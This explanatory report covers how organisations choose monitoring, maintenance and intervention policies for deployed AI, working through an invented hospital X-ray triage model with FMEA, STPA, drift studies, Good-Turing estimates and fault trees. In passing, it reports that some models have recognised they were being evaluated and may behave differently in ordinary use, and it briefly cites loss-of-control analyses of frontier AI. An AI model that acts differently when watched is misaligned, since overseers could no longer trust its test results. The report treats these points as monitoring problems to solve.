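# Choosing monitoring, maintenance and intervention policies for deployed AI systems under uncertainty

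## What has to be decided once an AI system is in use

An organisation that puts an AI system into service keeps making decisions about it for as long as it runs. It chooses what to measure, how large a change should raise an alarm, when to update the model, and when to limit the system or switch it off. Monitoring means collecting and analysing data about the running system to notice problems. Maintenance is the work that keeps the system performing as it should, such as repairing the software that supplies its data or retraining the model (fitting it again on newer data). An intervention is any action that changes how the system runs: restricting it, retraining it, rolling it back to an earlier version, suspending it or retiring it. The terms overlap, since retraining is both maintenance and an intervention. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a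 review of 136 papers, describes a sequence in which monitoring alerts engineers to a problem and maintenance then fixes it.

A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what action to take in response to what the organisation observes. It also names the person or mechanism that will carry out the action. An example is "If the weekly miss rate passes 8%, the head of radiology turns the sorting off." A statement like "We will keep an eye on accuracy" is not a policy because it specifies no threshold or action.

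In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to sort 1,000 chest X-rays a day, 50 of which show something urgent. The model puts about 900 images in a routine queue and sends the rest to the front. When healthy, it wrongly marks 4% of the urgent images as routine, or 2 a day. When degraded, it misses 20%, or 10 a day. If radiologists read every routine image, the hospital learns of each miss after 2 days. If they stop, it can learn of misses only from an audit of 90 routine images a day, which would find, on average, one miss every five days when the model is healthy and one a day when it is degraded. Staff can't directly observe which state the model is in, so they have to act on these counts, some of which arrive late.

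### Why testing before release does not settle it

The hospital will presumably have tested the model before using it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, gives several reasons why such tests fall short. Most take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. Many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, so a system can pass a test and later fail on the same input. Some models have also recognised that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

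Medicine uses several grades of evidence to assess an AI system before routine use, and *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what each can support. A retrospective test measures accuracy on stored cases. A reader study measures how clinicians perform with the model's help under controlled conditions. In a silent trial, the model processes live cases without showing clinicians its output. This can expose slow responses or incompatible data, but it cannot show how the output would affect clinicians' decisions. In one reader study the paper describes, three pathologists examined 167 slides for breast cancer in lymph nodes. Their mean sensitivity (the share of true cases found) was 81.2% without AI and 93.2% with it, though the difference was not statistically significant by the conventional standard (p = 0.09). Mean review time was 129 seconds a slide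 without AI and 58 with it. Yousef and colleagues decline to infer from these results that reports would be finished sooner or that patients would do better.

They also warn about test sets in which disease is more common than in the clinic. In the invented hospital, the healthy model sends about 100 images a day to the front of the queue, of which 48 are truly urgent, so an "urgent" mark is right about 48% of the time. On a test set in which half the images are urgent, the same model with the same error rates would have its "urgent" marks right about 95% of the time. A hospital that planned its staffing around the test figure would find on the first day that roughly half of its urgent queue was false alarms.

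### Failures, harms and changes in the data

A failure is an output or action that does not meet the system's requirements, and a harm is damage to someone or something that matters. A model that sorts X-rays fails when it marks an image of a collapsed lung as routine. The patient is harmed if the lung gets worse because nobody looked. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems together with their controls, separates failure from harm because people can contain a failure before it hurts anyone, and harm can occur without a failure. For example, the X-ray model might sort every image correctly and still leave routine patients waiting far longer than before.

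Models often fail because their data have changed, and the remedy depends on the kind of change. In covariate drift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. For example, the hospital opens a clinic for the elderly, and the model now sees more frail patients. In concept drift, that relation changes, as when the hospital revises its criteria and a previously routine image now counts as urgent. In data corruption, an upstream fault alters the inputs, as when a scanner update crops the edge of every image. Any of these could cause a jump in the number of images marked urgent. After concept drift, the hospital needs new labels and probably a new model. If a scanner update has corrupted the images, it needs to fix the scanner, because retraining would only adapt the model to the fault.

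Label delay, the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right, makes the causes harder to tell apart. The delay is two days for a missed X-ray when radiologists read the whole routine queue. Naveed and colleagues note that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers monitor its inputs and predictions as stand-ins for performance.

### Three sources of uncertainty

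Suppose the hospital eventually counts five missed urgent cases from one Tuesday. With 50 urgent images a day and a 4% miss rate, the chance of five or more misses is about 5%, so a model that is working normally will have such a day by chance about once every three weeks. Knowing the true miss rate exactly would not make Tuesday's count predictable, and a policy that suspends the model after every such day will often suspend it when it is working normally.

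The hospital may also not know the value of a quantity it knows it needs, such as the miss rate. More data reduce this kind of ignorance, and the hospital can calculate how much it needs. If a system shows no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Srivastava calculates that 29 trials without a failure put the bound below 0.10, 299 below 0.01, and 2,995 below 0.001, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many trials. The calculation also assumes that the trials come from the conditions of actual use, so a bound established in May is weak evidence of how the system will perform with scanners the hospital buys in June.

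Not knowing which failures exist is worse, because the hospital does not know what to count. The trading firm Knight Capital had such a failure on 1 August 2012, when it released software with a configuration error that reactivated dormant code. It lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff halted the system. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, treat the case as an unanticipated failure that spread faster than people could intervene. Thousands of clean trials for known faults would not have bounded the rate of this one if the trials never ran the dormant code. Measures that do not require identifying failures in advance can help, such as checking outcomes whatever their cause or capping how much the system can do before a person reviews it.

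### A frame for comparing policies

Policies differ in what they prevent and in what they cost, and comparing them takes a common measure. Srivastava and Sah write the expected loss per decision as a product:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity of the harm

Better models lower the probability of failure, while monitoring and intervention mostly lower the probability that a failure causes harm. Srivastava and Sah think that organisations neglect this second probability. In their hypothetical example, a lender handles 1,000 loan applications a month, with failures in 3% of decisions and an average loss of $50,000 when harm occurs. If 85% of failures go through without a human stopping them, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision, or $1.275 million a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of failures, the model still fails as often,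 but the expected loss falls to $225,000 a month. After paying $100,000 for the reviewers, the lender is $950,000 better off.

The whole gain depends on reviewers actually catching 85%, so Srivastava's later paper seems right not to count human involvement as a control until someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload.

One can take the protection apart further. Let d be the probability that the organisation detects a failure, t the probability that it acts in time once it has detected the failure, and c the probability that a timely action contains the failure. All three things have to happen for the harm to be avoided, so the protection works with probability d × t × c, and the share of the original harm that remains is:

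Remaining share = 1 − dtc

With d = 0.8, t = 0.7 and c = 0.9, the product is 0.504 and 49.6% of the harm remains. Each of the three numbers sounds respectable, yet together they remove only about half of the harm. Perfect detection would still leave 37%. Starting from these values, ten percentage points more on t remove another 7.2 points of harm, against 6.3 for d and 5.6 for c, so the best return per point comes from the weakest link. (Whether it is also the cheapest to improve is a separate matter, and for t the answer depends largely on staff capacity to respond.)

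The formula rests on assumptions that a user should check:

- Each probability is conditional on the step before. If alarms tend to go off on nights when nobody senior is on duty, t has to describe those nights and not the average day.
- Containment prevents all of the harm. In the X-ray case, a suspension two days after a miss may come too late for that patient while protecting later ones, so containment is partial and the formula overstates the benefit.
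- The failures that slip through stay as harmful as before, on average no worse than the ones that the organisation stops. Suppose instead that the 80% of failures it detects are the milder ones and account for only half of the harm. The remaining share is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 68.5%.

For the product of three factors, Srivastava and Sah assume that harm comes only through failure and that the degree of automation does not affect how often failures happen. They concede that the second assumption may not hold for Knight Capital, where heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing. In *R-BED*, Srivastava drops that assumption by conditioning every factor on the system as configured and on the preceding events. *R-BED* also accounts separately for misuse and for harm from intended behaviour. Neither framework has been validated empirically, as both papers acknowledge.

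The numbers people put into the framework are less trustworthy than the framework itself. For Knight Capital, Srivastava and Sah take the $440 million loss, assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that failure leads to harm, and solve for a failure probability of about 0.98 per release. But the equation describes average losses, so it cannot be used to infer a probability from a single actual loss. Had staff halted the same faulty release sooner and lost $44 million, the same calculation would have given a failure probability of about 0.10. Their estimates that better oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%, and better testing by 90%, have the same problem and are best read as illustrations.

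A full comparison also includes the reviewers and audits a policy requires and the disruption caused by unnecessary interventions. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between how often to intervene and the cost of intervening, with a policy that acts on measured reliability and signs of drift. Because an average can hide a rare disaster, Srivastava asks for a separate estimate of the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, even when the expected loss is low.

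### How often models get worse

The value of a policy depends partly on how often deployed models develop problems. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and compared its error at that point with its error on data from a later date. They had picked datasets without abrupt changes and models that started out accurate, so neither sudden shifts in the data nor poor initial models readily explain the result.

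That number is dated, and it was never a rate for deployed products. The models were not in use, and all of them predicted numerical quantities. Of the 32 datasets, 26 covered either airports or shares, so the 128 pairs are far from independent. The patterns Vela and colleagues describe are more useful than the percentage. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then broke down, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone cannot explain failures or serve as the trigger for retraining.

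A system in real use can show little drift at first. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The Administration trained this version on 2016 records and deployed it in January 2019. The researchers recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with patients' outcomes, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They found no significant drift on any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores, for which outcomes ran into 2019.

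Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of veterans in the top tenth of risk who were later hospitalized or died (the positive predictive value) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, which by the study's calculation meant 18,288 more false positives. Overall accuracy stayed stable, as did the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. A team monitoring only those two measures would have missed these changes.

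Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic, which changed how people used hospitals. Their yearly figures suggest that the pandemic explains only part of it. The positive predictive value works out at 18.4% for the 2018 scores and was 15.7% for those of December 2019, whose 90-day outcomes ran only to March 2020, so more than half of the fall came before most of the pandemic. The outcome also became rarer, falling from 3.76% of veterans to 2.97%, a drop of 21%, while the positive predictive value fell by 22%. Because the score is a percentile rank, the threshold always flags a tenth of patients, and when fewer patients fall seriously ill, more of the flags are wrong even if the ranking is just as good. The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's enriched test set.

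The change also affected which high-risk veterans were counted as receiving palliative care. The share who received it, which the Administration tracks, barely moved between the 2018 and 2020 scores (2.9% and 2.8%), but the proportion of false positives among those recipients rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

Other studies found widely varying amounts of decline. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier for questions on the Stack Exchange forums fell over 52 weeks from an AUC of about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing, while retraining every quarter kept it much steadier. *Drift Happens* (2026) reports decay of only 2.5% to 2.8% for five text classifiers on scientific papers. Fraud detectors in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) lost 24% to 30% of their F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) over four periods, and retraining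 reduced the decline but did not stop it. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found no general gradual decline across 16 series of computer-load forecasts, but found sudden spikes in error on some machines.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland in which mortality models stayed useful for over a year, then gradually declined. It also cites a study of UK cardiac surgery that found strong evidence of model degradation between 2012 and 2019. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) describes loss of performance after the training period as widespread, including among large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

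AI systems degrade often enough after deployment that an organisation should plan for it, but how much and how fast they degrade varies so much between tasks that no published rate can replace measurements of the organisation's own system.

### The state of practice

Rao and colleagues sort the possible measurements into six categories, which are helpful mainly as a check against watching accuracy alone.

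| Category | Object of measurement | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of urgent images in the routine queue |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Minutes from scan to sorted image |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency for the people involved | How often radiologists overrule the model |
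| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts to tamper with images or settings |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Use only on the approved patient group |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream | Longer waits for some groups of patients |

Rao and colleagues draw on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. This evidence records what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how many organisations have each problem. It also focuses more on generative AI, which produces text or images, though they consider the concepts relevant to other types.

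Practitioners said the field lacks trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and Rao and colleagues call its best practices and validated methods "nascent". The correct answers needed to check a running system often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. Drift is hard to detect, and participants wanted agreed baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the publication, lists as open questions how often to monitor and whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk. One workshop participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", which suggests that some organisations have alarms but no policy for responding to them.

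## Listing the ways a system can fail and estimating what the list leaves out

An organisation can't prepare a specific response to a failure nobody there has thought of, so safety engineers usually begin by listing failure modes, the ways a system can produce a wrong or harmful result. They have two established ways to make this list. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from 1940s military engineering, analysts break a process into steps and consider how each could fail. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed much later, analysts start from the losses they want to avoid and examine how the people and machines controlling the system could let them happen.

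### Failure mode and effects analysis

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, work through an FMEA for a hospital process in which a model analyses scans and doctors then decide on treatment. They borrow the procedure from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, which wrote it for radiation therapy. The analysts map the process from scan to treatment. For each step they write down how it could fail, what could cause the failure and what would follow for the patient. They then give each failure three scores from 1 to 10:

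- Occurrence (O) runs from a frequency below 0.01% to one above 5%.
- Severity (S) runs from no effect to catastrophe.
- Lack of detectability (D) runs from a chance below 0.01% that the failure goes unnoticed to a chance above 20%.

The product O × S × D is the risk priority number, and the team deals with the failures that have the highest numbers first. In the first round, the scorers ignore any safeguards already in place to avoid biasing the result.

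The highest number in this example is 240 (3 × 8 × 10), for wrong output from a model that is sensitive to small changes in its input. A hardware failure gets 5. Mercolli and colleagues gave the model's failure such a high score because they assumed they knew nothing about its robustness. Doctors who review the output would catch some errors, so a second round of scoring could lower D. The process is generic, and they warn readers not to use the scores as a reference.

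For the invented hospital, part of the analysis might look like this, with invented scores:

| Step | Failure mode | Possible cause | O | S | D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reaches the model | Edge of the image is missing | Scanner update | 2 | 6 | 4 | 48 |
| Model sorts the image | Urgent image goes to the routine queue | Model error | 5 | 8 | 1 | 40 |
| Radiologist reads the front of the queue | Urgent image waits behind false alarms | Too few staff | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |

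The healthy model missorts 2 urgent images among 1,000 a day, or 0.2%, which is near the middle of the occurrence scale. The detectability score (D) of 1 assumes that radiologists read every routine image and so find every miss. If they instead audit only 90 of the roughly 900 routine images, each miss has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. D then rises to 10 and the product to 400, which moves the failure from the bottom of the table to the top. The hospital's protection against model errors therefore depends almost entirely on radiologists reading every routine image. The score also counts a miss as detected even if staff find it only after the patient has waited two days.

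### Why the product misleads

The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how much worse one is than another. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats them as amounts, so the resulting ranking can be wrong.

Suppose that the occurrence and detectability scores rise in equal multiples between the ends of their ranges. Each step up in occurrence then roughly doubles the frequency, and each step in detectability multiplies the chance of going unnoticed by about 2.3. Now take two failures of severity 8. Failure A scores 5 for occurrence and 5 for detectability, so its product is 200. Failure B scores 2 and 10, for a product of 160. A happens in about 0.16% of cases and slips through in 0.29% of those, which makes roughly 5 undetected failures per million cases. B happens in 0.02% of cases and slips through in 20% of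 them, which makes 40 per million. A team that worked down the list would start with the failure that gets through about a ninth as often. (On a scale like this, adding the two scores would come closer to the truth than multiplying them.)

Ties are another problem, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different products. Mercolli and colleagues themselves question whether multiplying the scores is meaningful, and add that scoring is subjective and can vary widely. A hospital should use actual frequencies if it has them, and should look at every failure of the highest severity, even if its product is low.

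### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

STPA has four steps, which go as follows for the invented hospital.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts name the losses that the people affected would not accept. They then name the hazards, states of the system that lead to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. Here the loss is a patient harmed by late treatment, and the hazard is an urgent image lying unread in the routine queue. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, for example that no urgent image may lie there for more than four hours.
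2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The model controls the order of the images. The head of radiology can switch the sorting off, and relies on the daily count of misses to decide. A manager controls how many routine images the radiologists read.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analysts consider four possibilities: nobody takes it, someone takes it when it is harmful, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. The head of radiology might leave a degraded model on, switch off a healthy one on a day when staff cannot keep up without it, act two days late, or end a suspension before anyone has repaired the fault.
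4. **Loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why a competent person would do any of these things. Common reasons are missing feedback and a mistaken belief about the state of the system.

In one such scenario, after months of good results, the manager takes the radiologists off the routine queue and introduces the audit of 90 images. Before the change, the healthy model produced 2 known misses a day. Later the model degrades and misses 10 urgent images a day, of which the audit finds about one. The head of radiology sees that the daily count of known misses has halved and concludes that the sorting has improved.

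The FMEA table has no line for this scenario, in which the audit runs as designed, the manager follows the budget and the radiologists read what they are told to read. The table's entry for model errors shows how much depends on full reading, but not that ending full reading also makes a worse model look better. Once the analysts have the scenario, they can easily fix the problem by reporting misses as a share of the images checked. That share rises from 2 in 900 to 1 in 90, a fivefold increase that matches the model's real decline.

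*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. A thorough FMEA team could think of the same scenario, particularly if it maps the whole workflow as Mercolli and colleagues recommend. STPA makes this more likely because analysts have to write down what each decision-maker knows and where that knowledge comes from.

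### What published analyses have found

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three machine-learning systems: a linear model in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in premature infants, a Canadian system that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. To prepare for the insulin analysis, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months, while the sepsis analysis relied mainly on one meeting and a published article. They found that STPA's four steps carry over to AI but need adapting where a model is opaque, acts on its own or produces complex output. They also report that the analysis exposed hazards that build up from separate small issues, and that it let them trace each harm to someone able to reduce it. The evidence for these benefits is the analysts' own reflection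 on the work, so it is stronger evidence that STPA is workable than that it finds more than other methods.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company and concludes that, for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. It also describes a Google pilot on service reliability in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is little work for the benefit if the estimate is right, but people tend to overestimate in hindsight what they would have caught.

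*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This constraint matters for any system that changes in use, and an organisation can violate it by installing a better model and changing nothing else.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts FMEA to AI, with twelve failure modes, each listed with its typical causes, the signals that reveal it and the controls that limit it. The list includes failures between components. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed. The summary table leaves out the three scores, which seems sensible because those scores mean little without data.

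### Estimating what is missing

Neither method tells the analysts how much they have overlooked. Once a system is in use, its incident reports can provide a rough answer. Suppose that the invented hospital has 200 reports of problems with its X-ray sorting, that staff have classified each one by type, and that 30 types have appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next report will be of a new type:

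P(new type) ≈ types seen once / number of reports = 30 / 200 = 15%

If one of the 200 reports is removed at random, there is a 15% chance that the other 199 don't include its type, because 30 of the reports are the only ones of their type. The next report is in nearly the same position as the removed one if it comes from the same process as the others, so 15% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that its type will be new.

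Let pᵢ be the probability that a report is of type i. The expected number of types seen once in n independent reports is the sum over all types of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the expected total probability of all types absent from n − 1 reports. This method doesn't require an estimate of how many types exist.

The 15% estimate is uncertain. If another 15 types had appeared exactly twice, the usual large-sample approximation would give a 95% interval of about 8% to 22%. At four reports a week, a 15% rate means a new type roughly every 12 days at first, so the hospital can plan on needing someone to investigate that often. The hospital cannot infer from this rate how serious the new types will be, and the next one might be a mislabelled file or the equivalent of Knight Capital's dormant code.

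Like the bound on failure rates in the previous section, the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. New scanners can introduce faults that never appeared in the old reports, and the true chance of a new type could then be far above 15%. The chance could also be lower if the new scanners remove the source of many of the rare faults.

Selective reporting can distort the estimate in either direction. Suppose staff get tired of a familiar fault and stop reporting it, so that 100 of the 200 reports are never written. The 30 rare types remain, and the estimate doubles to 30%. If staff report only the problems that have a box on the form, the estimate falls towards zero. Other failures go unreported because nobody notices them. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in ordinary work,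 from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute publishes the series as its authors' personal views.) An urgent image that nobody opens is a hidden failure. Good-Turing estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new type of failure, which may differ greatly from the chance that the next failure will be of a new type.

The estimate also depends on how the hospital defines a type of incident. If each report counts as its own type, because no two images are alike, the estimate is 100%. If the hospital has one category for bad inputs and one for bad outputs, both soon appear many times and the estimate is zero. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its results, the agent's conduct, and the wider network and its governance. The scheme helps find causes, but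 it is too coarse for this calculation, and a severe incident can belong to all four levels at once. A workable rule is that two incidents are the same type if the same repair would have prevented both. The hospital should settle the rule before anyone counts.

If a hospital uses only recent reports because it worries about old data, the shorter window raises the estimate even when nothing has changed. For a process that always has the same 100 equally likely types of fault, the expected estimate is 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 14%, with 200 reports and 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%, with only the latest 50. Both figures are correct, because a type missing from the last 50 reports may have appeared in the 150 before them. To find out whether new kinds of failure are becoming more common, the hospital should compare windows with equal numbers of reports, such as the latest 100 and the 100 before those.

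To work out how often a system fails, an organisation needs to record how much people use it as well as how many incidents occur. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with 479 cases in which self-driving cars under test in California left autonomous mode. Ranking the manufacturers by total events would give a different order from ranking them by events per mile. When they have only accounts of incidents, with no record of use, they classify the causes but don't calculate failure rates.

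### The dispute over lists

People disagree about how much effort a list of failures deserves, especially for general-purpose AI, where the possible uses have no clear boundary. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues for a systematic search. Probabilistic risk assessment, long standard in nuclear power, estimates the likelihood and severity of accidents from the sequences of events that lead to them. The paper criticises current practice because benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) can show that a system can cause harm but not that it can't. Testers who fail to elicit a dangerous ability may have tried the wrong way. They also tend to return to hazards that people already discuss, and often don't write down their assumptions.

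In this framework, assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it can affect. For each entry, they imagine that property at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and write scenarios for the harm that could follow. They consider harm from the system's skill at dangerous tasks as well as from its poor performance on useful ones. They assign each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten, and use a table to convert the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. They record their evidence and assumptions as they go.

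This avoids some of the problems with risk priority numbers, because each likelihood level stands for a stated range of odds. But the summary shows only the highest risk level in each group, so ten scenarios at level 6 look the same as one, and a reader has to consult the accompanying matrix to see the difference.

Wisakanto and colleagues call it impossible to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm, and the project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, describes a similar limit on mapping every path from a system's properties to harm. They prefer rough answers about many hazards to precise answers about a few. They also acknowledge that the estimates are subjective, that ready-made categories may narrow what assessors imagine, and that a deep assessment may take more staff and time than an organisation has. Specialists who reviewed the framework liked how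 it breaks scenarios down, but its spreadsheet was an early test version, and favourable reviews do not show that its users find more hazards than ordinary testers do.

One objection is that this approach works for known hazards, but a longer list will not cover the rest. Traditional safety engineering developed around parts such as brakes and landing gear, whose failure rates engineers can measure. A system that interprets images also receives inputs unlike anything in its training data, so on this view it needs novelty detection, a way to recognise such inputs and act cautiously. The X-ray model could pass any unusual image to a radiologist, without anyone having to list in advance what makes images unusual.

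Novelty detection is worth having, but it covers only part of the gap. No check on the images would catch the hospital revising its criteria for urgency or the manager ending the full reading of the routine queue, because neither change alters the images. Someone also has to decide beforehand what happens to flagged images and how many the radiologists can handle, which again calls for the kind of analysis that STPA provides.

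The other objection is that AI is not mature enough for the method. The engineer in MIRI's essay points out that industrial risk assessors usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models, while AI developers have benchmarks. In the engineer's view, traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than humans, so developers should not build it for now. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also describe AI risk modelling as fragmented and "still in its infancy", but they draw a different conclusion. They want developers to model risks repeatedly as evidence comes in, and researchers to work on AI whose safety they can prove, because the mature industries they compared combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events.

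Mercolli and colleagues answer the objection about maturity with an example from medicine. Proton therapy facilities are often one-of-a-kind prototypes with almost countless parts that could fail, and a clinic that uses uncertified equipment in one takes full responsibility for managing the risk. In their view, radiation oncology has shown that complex and unreliable systems can fit into a workflow that keeps patients very safe, and they propose the same kind of workflow analysis for AI. In their own example, they had no details of the model's robustness, so they assumed it was unreliable and continued the analysis. A hospital can treat its X-ray model the same way. The objection therefore weakens the probability estimates more than the list of failures. Without failure data, a probability may be little better than a guess, but a team can still notice that the head of radiology would learn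 of a degraded model too late. The objection is much stronger for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible, because nobody can correct the list afterwards.

It would be fairly simple to test directly whether structured methods produce better lists. Two teams could analyse the same system before release, one with a structured method and one without, and the organisation could compare their lists with the following year's incidents. The case for structured lists currently rests on demonstrations, expert judgement and analogies with older industries. An organisation with a structured list still needs safeguards that work whatever the cause of a failure, and later sections cover how to choose them.

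## Calculating risk with fault trees and Bayesian networks

Many serious failures happen only when several things go wrong at once, and a list of failure modes does not give the probability of that happening. A fault tree is a diagram for calculating that probability. It has one unwanted event at the top and, below it, the simpler failures that can combine to cause it. Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, traces the method to engineers at Bell Labs, who introduced it in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile.

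After an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). The nuclear industry turned to such calculations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook*.

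### A tree for one kind of delay

In the invented hospital, an image goes to the front of the queue if either the model or the doctor who requested the scan marks it urgent. An urgent finding waits too long if the model misses it (probability 0.04) and the doctor does not mark it (probability 0.25). An AND gate joins these two events, because both have to occur. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply:

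P(delay) = 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01

With 50 urgent images a day, the hospital can expect 0.5 delays a day. If the model degrades and misses 20% of urgent images, the hospital can expect 2.5 delays a day.

The output event of an OR gate happens if any one of its input events happens. Suppose the software that carries both marks to the queue loses them for 0.4% of images. This loss alone causes a delay, so an OR gate joins it to the AND gate. The chance of a delay rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.996, or about 0.014, which is 0.7 delays a day.

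A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that together cause the top event, where removing any one of them would prevent it. The hospital's tree has two. One contains the model's miss and the doctor's omission, and the other contains only the software fault. A perfect model would eliminate the first, but the software fault would still cause 0.2 delays a day. Cut sets with a single member deserve attention first, because one failure is enough to cause the top event.

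Cut sets also help avoid a common arithmetic mistake. Ruijters and Stoelinga's main example includes a computer with two processors, either of which can do the work alone, and one power supply that feeds both. Their diagram shows the power supply twice, once under each processor. If each of the three parts fails with probability 0.01, someone who works up the diagram gate by gate would give each half a failure probability of about 0.02 and multiply the two to get 0.0004. But the power supply is a cut set on its own and disables both halves with probability 0.01, so the right answer is about 0.0101, some 25 times higher.

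### When failures are not independent

Nobody at the hospital has checked that the model's misses and the doctors' omissions are independent. Without that assumption, the two probabilities only limit the answer to a range, known as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The probability that two events both happen is at most the smaller of their two probabilities. It is at least their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. For the hospital, the probability of a delay is therefore between 0 and 0.04, or between 0 and 2 delays a day. It is 0 if doctors mark every image that the model misses, and 0.04 if they mark none.

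Adding safeguards may not narrow this range. A third check that fails 10% of the time would cut the product to 0.001, but the upper bound would stay at 0.04 because all three checks could still fail on the same images.

A common cause is one condition that makes several safeguards fail together. Suppose that 10% of urgent cases are subtle, with faint signs on the image and mild symptoms. The model misses 22% of these cases, and doctors leave 70% of them unmarked. For the other cases, the figures are 2% and 20%. The overall rates are still 0.04 and 0.25, and the two failures are independent within each group. But the probability of a delay is 0.1 × 0.22 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.019, almost double the first estimate.

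*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) gives the correct rule for dependent events, which is to multiply the probability of one event by the probability of the other given the first. In the example with subtle cases, doctors leave 47.5% of the missed images unmarked, so the probability of a delay is 0.04 × 0.475 = 0.019. The hospital can measure this percentage directly while radiologists still read the whole routine queue. About 60 misses occur in a month, which is enough to estimate the percentage at roughly 35% to 60%, and therefore the probability of a delay at roughly 0.014 to 0.024. That range is much narrower than 0 to 0.04, and the hospital can calculate it without knowing the common cause.

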